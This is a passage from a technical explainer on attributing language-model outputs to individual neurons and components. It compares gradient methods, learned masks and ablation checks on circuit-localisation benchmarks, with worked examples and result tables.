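A GIM score therefore doesn't estimate the effect of ablating one component. Edin and colleagues defend this with the example of a firing squad in which two soldiers each fire a fatal shot. They consider both soldiers responsible, even though either shot alone would have killed the prisoner. They don't extend the argument to components that start contributing only after an ablation. Zero is the right score for a redundant neuron if the goal is to predict what would happen without it, but a poor one if the goal is to identify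 which neurons produced the output.

They compared methods on seven models and six datasets by scoring input tokens and removing them cumulatively. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the output, as a share of its original value, when the highest-scoring tokens go first, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when the lowest-scoring tokens go first, so lower is better. Cumulative removal suits redundant tokens because it eventually removes all the copies. These are results for two of the models on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset:

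| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: comprehensiveness / sufficiency | Qwen2.5 1.5B: comprehensiveness / sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.46 / 0.71 | 0.43 / 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.03 / 0.67 |
| AttnLRP | 0.65 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 0.23 |
| GIM | 0.69 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.31 |

GIM was best on most combinations of model and dataset, but AttnLRP was usually close and sometimes better. In a separate test on the models' internal representations, GIM was clearly better in early layers, while integrated gradients was slightly better in middle and late layers.

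The second and third changes, which earlier methods already used, produced large improvements on their own. The temperature change improved results further for most models but sometimes worsened them for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and Edin and colleagues couldn't establish why. They caution that a higher temperature affects the gradients in several ways, so the improvement may not come from correcting redundancy. They didn't test single feed-forward neurons.

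### Backups in later layers

The redundant components described so far were all active before any ablation. A network can also compensate in response to an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes several earlier findings of this kind, including backup attention heads and late feed-forward neurons that counteract an earlier head. Ablating that head weakens the neurons' opposing effect, so the output changes less than the head's own contribution would suggest.

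*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracks this compensation in Pythia-410M, a small language model, while removing ten retrieval heads one at a time. As the surviving retrieval heads contribute less, the backup response grows. Other heads that normally suppress copying become less active, and by the tenth removal they have almost stopped suppressing it.

These two kinds of self-repair affect gradients differently. Suppose a neuron with activation a = 1 adds a to the target, and a later neuron opposes it by adding −0.9a. The total gradient is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Multiplying by a gives a score of 0.1, which equals the effect of ablating the first neuron. The gradient includes this opposing effect because the later neuron responds to small changes in a.

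We can replace the opposing neuron with a backup, b = max(0, 0.9 − a), which also adds its activation to the target. At a = 1 the backup is inactive and scores 0. Small changes in a don't activate it, so the first neuron scores 1. If we ablate the first neuron, the backup's activation rises to 0.9 and the target falls by only 0.1. The first neuron's score is therefore ten times the effect of ablating it alone, but it equals the effect of removing both neurons.

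One way to look for silent backups is to remove the main circuit, then measure which components have become important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this and found that some components that seemed weak in the intact model mattered once the circuit was gone.

Not every behaviour has such a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits for telling living from non-living things in four models, removed them and repeated the gradient-based search on what remained. The second search found almost nothing in any model. This is evidence against a compact backup, but the search could miss a more diffuse one.

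### Effects that cancel

If a neuron directly promotes an answer but also causes later layers to suppress it, the neuron's total effect is the difference between two larger effects. Kramár and colleagues identified this as a reason attribution patching misses neurons. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the true indirect effect is −4, for a total of 1. If the straight-line estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by 25%, putting it at −5, the estimated total is 0 and the neuron is missed.

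AtP\*, an improved method from 2024, combines the exact softmax calculation from the previous section with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. GradDrop then adds up the magnitudes of the resulting scores and divides the total by the number of layers minus one.

For example, a neuron in layer 1 of a four-layer model might have its whole indirect effect pass through layer 3. Blocking layer 3 leaves the direct effect of 5. Blocking layer 2 or 4 leaves the cancelled score of 0, and blocking layer 1 gives 0 because it removes the neuron's own output. The final score is 5 / 3 = 1.67. This overestimates the true effect of 1, but it makes the neuron a candidate for exact testing again. In a 32-layer model the same calculation gives 5 / 31 = 0.16, so the neuron may still rank low.

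GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half as many passes if an implementation reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia-12B with a prompt about Barcelona and Spain and a reference prompt about Beijing and China. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three most seriously underestimated neurons they highlight.

For two of these neurons, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so its low score must have another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes. Averaging over many prompts made GradDrop less helpful, because a neuron whose effects cancel on one prompt often has a visible effect on another.

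### Switching off many neurons at once

A model could run faster if it skipped the neurons with the lowest scores for each token. This requires removing thousands of neurons together, but each score estimates the effect of removing one neuron alone. Song, Yin and colleagues point out in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* (MLSys 2026) that switching off neurons in one layer changes the activations and gradients in later layers. Scores computed beforehand are then out of date. Recomputing them after each layer would solve this, but it takes many forward and backward passes.

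Their alternative is to add a correction to each neuron's score:

corrected score = x × g + ½ × |x| × G

Here x is the neuron's activation, g is its gradient, and G is the square root of the sum of the squared gradients of all neurons in the layer. According to the derivation, switching off the neuron causes an error between zero and |x| × G. In Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the errors averaged about 0.47 of the upper bound, so the method uses half of that bound.

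The derivation makes two doubtful assumptions. It requires the scores in one layer to have the same sum as those in any later layer, which holds for positively homogeneous networks but not for transformers. It also assumes that switching off a neuron leaves the gradients in its own layer unchanged. This fails for min(1, a + b), where b starts to matter when a is switched off.

They tested the correction on Llama 3 8B by switching off the lowest-scoring feed-forward neurons and attention heads in each layer. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure word overlap with reference answers, on the question-answering test TruthfulQA. The intact model scored 26.52.

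| Share switched off | Activation alone | Activation × gradient | Magnitude of the product | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.95 | 20.73 | 18.35 | 29.30 |
| 20% | 16.97 | 7.78 | 16.48 | 27.80 |
| 40% | 15.80 | 5.00 | 12.86 | 26.08 |
| 60% | 11.97 | 3.59 | 6.89 | 21.66 |
| 80% | 2.76 | 1.71 | 3.22 | 7.97 |

The uncorrected score did worse than activation alone once more than 10% of the units were off, partly because the score is signed. Neurons that strongly lower the target get the lowest scores, so this method removes some very influential neurons first. Ranking by the magnitude of the product avoids that and did much better from 20% onwards, though it still didn't beat activation alone at most settings.

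The correction favours neurons with large activations, whatever their own gradient. In a layer of 10,000 neurons with equally large gradients, G is 100 times any single gradient, so a neuron's own gradient changes its corrected score by at most 2%, and the ranking is almost the same as ranking by activation alone. The corrected score did far better than activation alone, so a few neurons probably account for most of the gradient in each layer.

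BLEU is a crude measure of the damage. In one example with half the units switched off, an answer containing a stretch of nonsense scored 6.01, while the intact model's answer scored 6.39. Song and colleagues describe the loss with 60% switched off as within 5%, but they mean percentage points. The score fell from 26.52 to 21.66, a drop of 18%. Performance fell much more on translation. On German to English, Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.68 intact, 40.60 with 10% switched off according to the corrected score, and 0.19 with half switched off.

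### What a low score allows

If the estimate is accurate, a neuron with a score near zero can be removed while all the others stay in place. Whether it can be removed along with other low-scoring neurons depends on why its score is low. If its activation already equals the reference value, ablating it changes nothing, whichever other neurons are removed, as long as its activation stays at that value. A backup neuron in a later layer doesn't meet this condition, because it becomes active once earlier neurons are removed. If the activation is large and only the gradient is near zero, as in min(1, a + b), removing other neurons can make the gradient large.

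The highest-scoring neurons may not include all the relevant ones. *FlyHack* (2026) measured the exact effect of ablating each of 604 connections in networks modelled on a fly's visual system. When only the connections with the largest individual effects were kept, it took a median of 320 to reproduce the network's response to motion on at least six of eight clips.

A direct check is to ablate all the low-scoring neurons together. If the output changes, the researcher can remove them in smaller batches and recompute the scores after each batch. In a related check, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the neurons outside their shortlist. For each neuron, they compare the average effect of subsets that include it with that of subsets that don't.

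In the min(1, a + b) example, if each ablated subset includes each neuron with a probability of one half, subsets that include neuron a reduce the target by 0.5 on average and subsets without a don't reduce it at all, so the check detects the pair. If each neuron is included with a probability of 1%, the difference is only 0.01, so small random subsets can miss redundant neurons almost as easily as single ablations do.

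## How well the selected neurons hold up under test

Researchers separately test whether the scores are accurate, whether the selected neurons together reproduce the output, and how the group compares with other groups of neurons. They do this because the scores can correctly predict the effect of ablating each neuron even when the selected neurons together explain little of the output. A group can also reproduce the output when its members' scores are inaccurate.

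### What counts as evidence

Comparing the scores with exact ablation effects shows whether the linear estimate is accurate. The correlation across all neurons is a weak check, because most neurons have almost no effect and nearly any score matches the ablation results for those. Counting how many of the neurons with the largest ablation effects are on the shortlist is more useful.

Answering that exactly would require ablating every neuron, so in practice people test a sample. If someone ablates 300 random neurons from outside the shortlist and none of them matters, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the neurons outside it matter. But 1% of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B is almost 4,600, so the score could still have missed several dozen important ones.

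Faithfulness is the share of the output that remains when only the selected neurons work normally. It tests the neurons as a group instead of testing their individual scores, so it can reveal that a list of individually important neurons is missing something they all depend on.

A faithful group of neurons should still be compared with a control, and random neurons are a weak control. If 1,000 of Llama's neurons matter to some output, a random group of 40 contains 0.09 of them on average, so a method that finds only two of the 1,000 already does better than chance.

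Random neurons also tend to come from different layers than the selected ones, and ablation does much more damage in some layers than in others. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-1B, a 16-layer language model. When they replaced the first feed-forward block's activations at a sentence's subject with their averages, the loss on the verb rose by about 0.82, so the verb's probability typically fell by more than half. The same ablation in layer 5 had almost no effect.

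Each of the following controls tests a different explanation for why ablating the selected neurons changes the output:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Other neurons from the same layers | These layers are sensitive to any disturbance |
| Neurons that score high on equally many unrelated prompts | The selected neurons are general-purpose |
| Neurons with similar activations | Ablating any very active neurons does damage |
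| The selected neurons on unrelated prompts | The group affects every output |

One control group can match several properties at once. A selected group would have a larger effect than all of 99 matched groups by luck 1% of the time. The shuffled groups that Shilov and colleagues used to compare scores come close to this standard, because the swaps preserved each neuron's layer and the number of groups it belonged to.

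### The circuit-localisation benchmark

Papers on attribution often use their own tasks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to fix this. Its circuit-localisation track covers four tasks: working out who receives a gift, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B.

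A method ranks the model's components, which are usually attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, or the connections between them. The benchmark then keeps the top-ranked share and replaces everything else with its activations on a matched prompt that has a different answer. Faithfulness is

(logit difference with the circuit − logit difference with nothing kept) / (logit difference of the full model − logit difference with nothing kept)

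Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model and −4 when every component comes from the matched prompt. A circuit that gives 2 has a faithfulness of 6/8 = 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that oppose the right answer.

Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, so that the result doesn't depend on a single cutoff. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. If faithfulness is 1.5 over half the range of sizes and 0.5 over the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a circuit that matches the model perfectly, but CMD is 0.5 instead of 0.

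CPR is suited to finding components that help the model answer correctly. CMD may be more useful for explaining everything the model does on a task, including unwanted behaviour, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition built on the benchmark.

Both measures mostly reflect large circuits. Circuits with up to 1% of the components account for 0.9% of the area, while those with more than half account for 50%. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, point out that a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 just because faithfulness must reach 1 when the circuit includes every component.

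They therefore add a third measure, compactness. It is the share of prompts on which the circuit favors the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so going from 0.1% to 1% of the model counts as much as going from 10% to 100%.

### Why does the score fail on addition?

Arora, Acharya and colleagues tested several methods on Llama-3.1-8B, including tasks that aren't part of the original benchmark. Their version of gradient times input is the attribution patching score, with the gradient taken on the original prompt and a matched prompt as the reference. These are the CPR values for heads and feed-forward blocks on subject-verb agreement with a phrase between subject and verb, and on addition:

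| Method | Agreement | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gradient times input | 1.21 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| Expected gradients | 1.26 | 1.18 |
| AttnLRP | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| Node Pruning (learned mask) | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| DBM (learned mask) | 1.22 | 1.40 |
| MAttr (learned mask) | 1.51 | 1.89 |

On agreement, a single gradient works nearly as well as the average gradient along a path, but on addition it does no better than a random ranking. The poor result extends beyond addition, since gradient times input also scored 0.14 on three related tasks about months, weekdays and hours.

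The paper doesn't explain the collapse, but its results narrow down the possible causes. Each method in the table used about 2,000 backward passes, so the number of gradient computations isn't the reason. Like gradient times input, expected gradients takes only one gradient per prompt, but at a random point between the two prompts instead of always at the original one. That change raised the score from 0.14 to 1.18, so the slope at the original prompt must poorly predict what happens further along the path.

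The same failure appears on the benchmark's own addition task. Integrated gradients scored 0.48 with five points on the path and 1.22 with ten. AttnLRP scored 1.21 although it takes its gradient only at the original prompt, so changing the rules of the backward pass can also fix the problem. But RelP, which changes many of the same rules, scored 0.35. AttnLRP and RelP differ mainly in how they treat attention, so attention is a plausible source of the error.

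Gradient times input had a compactness of 0.05 on this task, the value a ranking gets if only the circuit with every component favors the right answer. So even the circuit with half the components must have lacked something essential. One essential feed-forward block with a wrongly negative score could cause this by itself, because a signed ranking would add it near the end. A finding by Arora, Acharya and colleagues supports this explanation. The weaker gradient methods differed from their own method on feed-forward blocks but not on attention heads.

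The collapse is compatible with the earlier result that gradient times activation recovered 61% of the known addition neurons in layer 18, because the earlier test was set up differently. It ranked neurons within one layer by the magnitude of their scores, so a wrong sign couldn't lower a neuron's rank and scores didn't have to be comparable across layers. It also used a reference value of zero.

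When Arora, Acharya and colleagues ranked single feed-forward neurons instead of whole blocks, the collapse disappeared from the CPR but not entirely from compactness. Each cell below gives CPR, then compactness:

| Method | Agreement | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.24 / 0.02 |
| Gradient times input | 1.92 / 0.63 | 1.00 / 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.94 / 0.69 | 0.99 / 0.51 |
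| AttnLRP | 2.07 / 0.65 | 1.19 / 0.42 |
| DBM | 7.40 / 0.26 | 3.55 / 0.25 |
| MAttr | 7.66 / 0.62 | 5.52 / 0.46 |
| MAttr, trained more on small circuits | 5.73 / 0.70 | 3.71 / 0.49 |

On addition, the two gradient methods have practically the same CPR, but integrated gradients has nearly twice the compactness. Integrated gradients is therefore the better choice for a short list of addition neurons, which CPR alone would not have shown. The compactness of gradient times input on addition is more than ten times that of a random ranking but only about half that of the best methods, so beating random neurons is again weak evidence that a method works well.

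### Learned masks

A learned mask finds the important components by training. MAttr, short for Matryoshka Attribution, gives each component a score, starting at zero, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a pair of matched prompts and a random budget k, the number of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher weights for higher scores.
3. Run the model with each component's output mixed from two sources. A component with a weight of 0.8 keeps 80% of what it computes and takes the other 20% from the matched prompt.
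4. Compute how the logit difference depends on the scores, and change the scores to increase it.

Varying the budget produces one ranking that has to work for circuits of every size. DBM and Node Pruning train a mask for one sparsity level at a time, and covering all sizes this way takes about 50 times as much computation as MAttr.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that MAttr's first training step, averaged over budgets, gives a weighted version of integrated gradients, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. A version of MAttr without learning also performed about as well as integrated gradients, so the improvement comes from the later steps, when the low-scoring components are already partly switched off. MAttr can then detect a component that matters only when others are missing, which a gradient on the intact model can't do.

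The table below compares the compute each method needs with its average CPR over the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task, again for heads and feed-forward blocks. The average for exact patching comes from the paper's individual results.

| Method | Passes per task | Average CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 100–1,000 backward | 0.46 |
| RelP | 100–1,000 backward | 0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 100–1,000 backward | 1.32 |
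| GIM | 100–1,000 backward | 1.31 |
| Expected gradients | 100–1,000 backward | 1.31 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 1,000–10,000 backward | 1.30 |
| Node Pruning | 3,000 backward | 1.35 |
| DBM | 3,000 backward | 1.48 |
| MAttr | 500 backward | 2.06 |
| Exact patching, one component at a time | 63,000–144,000 forward | 1.15 |

Exact patching takes by far the most compute but gives worse circuits than several gradient methods. It measures each component's individual effect correctly, but as with redundant neurons, individual effects don't determine what a group does. So choosing components by an estimate that perfectly matches single ablations can still give a poor circuit.

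The learned masks' lead is less clear than their CPR suggests. On the agreement task, DBM and Node Pruning did slightly worse than integrated gradients for heads and blocks. For single neurons, their CPR was very high, but their small circuits were much worse than those found with gradient times input.

MAttr's training also maximises the logit difference, which is what CPR rewards. Its CPR of 7.66 on agreement means its circuits favour the right verb far more strongly than the full model does. This implies a CMD, which measures distance from the full model's behaviour, of at least 6.66. A random ranking whose faithfulness stays between 0 and 1 would have a CMD of only 0.74. MAttr is very good at finding neurons that support the right answer, but these figures don't show that its circuits behave like the full model.

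The choice of measure probably also explains part of a disagreement about RelP. RelP does much worse than integrated gradients in the table. But Arora and colleagues, who applied RelP to neuron circuits, report that on Llama 3.1 it had the best CMD on three of the benchmark's tasks and the second best on the other two. A method that also ranks opposing components correctly can do well on CMD without a high CPR.

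### How stable is the ranking?

If a small change in the method produces a different list of neurons, the list partly reflects the method rather than the model. Yao and colleagues checked this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, using sentences such as "The key to the cabinet". They scored neurons with RelP on 400 sentence pairs, with a reference value of zero and the log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one as the target.

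The first variation replaced RelP with integrated gradients, using eight points on the path. The two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. The second variation kept RelP but changed the reference value to the activation on the matched sentence. This left the top 50 the same and preserved 944 of the top 1,024.

Changing how gradients flow made a much bigger difference. The original version stops gradients from flowing through other feed-forward blocks, so a neuron's score doesn't include its effect on neurons in later layers. When Yao and colleagues removed this restriction, 42 of the top 50 neurons stayed on the list but only 356 of the top 1,024 did.

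Chance would produce far fewer than 356 shared neurons. With 8,192 neurons in each of 16 layers and three token positions, two random lists of 1,024 would share about three. Still, almost two-thirds of the longer list depends on whether indirect effects are included, and neither choice is wrong. Blocking them undervalues neurons that act through later neurons, while including them can count the same effect twice, once for an earlier neuron and once for the later one that passes it on.

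The two long lists nevertheless performed almost equally well under intervention. Together with the relevant attention heads, one was 97.6% necessary and the other 94.9%. The simplest explanation is that the top-ranked neurons produce most of the effect, so it makes little difference which lower-ranked ones are included. In the original version, the top 16 neurons alone accounted for 52% of the necessity that the full list added to the heads.

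A neuron's rank near the bottom of a long list therefore deserves little weight. Agreement between RelP and integrated gradients at the top doesn't prove that the ranking is correct, since both methods rely on gradients and may share errors. The comparison also covers only one grammatical task, and the failure on addition shows how much a method's reliability can vary between tasks.

### General objections to attribution

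Three well-known objections apply to attribution methods in general. Researchers first demonstrated them for input features, such as pixels, so it isn't clear how far they extend to neurons inside a network.

**Randomised weights.** *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer. An explanation of what a network has learned should change when its learned weights are replaced. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, changed little. Gradient times input still showed the outline of the object, because it multiplies the gradient by the image itself.

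Sundararajan and Taly replied that earlier results of this kind depended on ignoring the sign of the scores and on counting pixels whose score is zero by construction. With both corrected, integrated gradients for the trained and the random network were uncorrelated. Another problem, raised by Binder and colleagues (2023), is that randomising the later layers leaves the activations in earlier layers unchanged, so a correct explanation should stay partly the same.

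Suppose one neuron's activation is 100 times another's, and randomising the weights in later layers gives both neurons independent gradients from the same normal distribution. The more active neuron will have the larger gradient-times-activation score in magnitude 99.4% of the time. A ranking that survives randomisation may therefore mostly reflect activation size. That would be a reason to compare the selected neurons with equally active ones, but ablating the selected neurons in the trained network tests more directly whether they matter.

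Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017) that invisible changes to an image can produce a very different heatmap without changing the predicted class. They demonstrated this for gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) traced the effect to the strong curvature of the network's function and found that smoothing the function makes explanations more robust.

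The same problem can arise with internal neurons. In the earlier threshold example, the score jumped as the activation passed 1, although the true effect barely changed. The practical risk is smaller for language models than for image models, because nobody can change a word by an invisible amount and averaging over hundreds of prompts reduces the influence of any single unstable score. Scoring a few paraphrases of each prompt takes little compute and shows whether the ranking is stable. A changed ranking isn't always an error, since the network may actually process the new wording differently.

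*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) considers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. A complete method's scores add up to the total change in the output. When the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method scores each feature by its own function alone. According to Arora, Acharya and colleagues' summary of the result, any complete and linear method can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how the model responds to changes near the given input.

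For example, a neuron might have a reference value of 0 and an activation of 2 in two different networks. In the first, the target equals the activation. In the second, the target rises from 0 to 3 at an activation of 1.5, then falls to 2 at an activation of 2. Integrated gradients gives the neuron a score of 2 in both networks, but a small increase in its activation raises the target in the first and lowers it in the second.

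| | Steady rise | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times activation | 2 | −4 |
| True effect of ablation | 2 | 2 |
| Effect of a small increase | Up | Down |

The proof concerns input features, but the example shows that the same reasoning works for activations, which are inputs to the rest of the network. The theorem doesn't rule out using a complete method to estimate the effect of ablation, and integrated gradients estimates it correctly in the example. The theorem also doesn't generally cover gradient times activation, because those scores don't add up to the output in a transformer. In the example, gradient times activation gives the correct direction for the small change but misestimates the effect of ablation.

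Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then testing the model on it directly, because repeated evaluations can beat more elaborate attribution methods. Arora, Acharya and colleagues argue that MAttr follows this advice by letting the user choose what to optimise, and that the theorem doesn't apply to it because it is neither complete nor linear. The evidence that MAttr works is its benchmark results, since a method can fall outside the theorem and still perform badly.

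### A workflow for selecting neurons

Yao and colleagues combined gradient scores with interventions to find a small agreement circuit in Pythia-1B. The steps below extend their procedure. Step 3 is based on the frequency filters of Chen, Dejl and Toni. Yao and colleagues don't report ablating the neurons on which two scoring methods disagreed (step 4) or using matched control groups (step 5).

1. **Separate the prompts.** Use one set to find neurons and another to test them. Yao and colleagues used 400 sentence pairs for the first and 192 new pairs for the second.
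2. **Make a shortlist.** Score every neuron with a cheap gradient method, then test the top 16, 32, 64 and so on until the group is as necessary and sufficient as required. A fixed length can be far off. Early in training, Pythia-1B needed 555 neurons at the subject to reach 50% on both measures, but only 31 by the end.
3. **Mark general-purpose neurons.** Score the shortlist on unrelated prompts and discount neurons that often rank high. Keep their original scores as well.
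4. **Recheck with a costlier method.** Run integrated gradients and ablate the neurons on which the two methods disagree. On one graphics card, scoring all neurons at one position took about 40 seconds with RelP and two minutes with integrated gradients.
5. **Ablate neurons singly and in groups.** Ablate each candidate alone, then the whole group. After that, remove one neuron at a time from the group, drop the one that matters least, and repeat. Compare the result with control groups matched for layer and frequency.
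6. **Test what was left out.** Ablate the neurons outside the group to look for ones the score missed, and try the group on different kinds of text.

Testing a group once took one or two seconds, so steps 5 and 6 are quick for a short list. Testing each of the 131,072 neurons at one position separately would take at least 36 hours.

Yao and colleagues started with 21 neurons, some from RelP and a few from another method, and dropped three that made little difference. The final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Averaging out its activations lowered the model's preference for the right verb from 3.48 to 0.76, which makes the circuit 78% necessary. They measured sufficiency by swapping activations rather than ablating everything else. Inserting the circuit's activations from "The keys to the cabinet" into the run on "The key to the cabinet" moved the model's preference 83% of the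 way to the plural verb.

The attention head accounts for much of this, since it was 67% necessary and 68% sufficient by itself. The 18 neurons added 11 and 15 percentage points, bringing the circuit to 78% and 83%. The head together with all the neurons in the layers and positions under study reached 83% and 88%, so the small circuit captures most of the effect available there. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they made several judgement calls in building it.

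The circuit also worked on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, where it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient. But it failed when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The sentences used to find the circuit all ended in a noun, so some of the selected neurons may depend on a noun in that position. Testing this would require repeating the search on sentences with adverbs and checking which neurons are selected both times.
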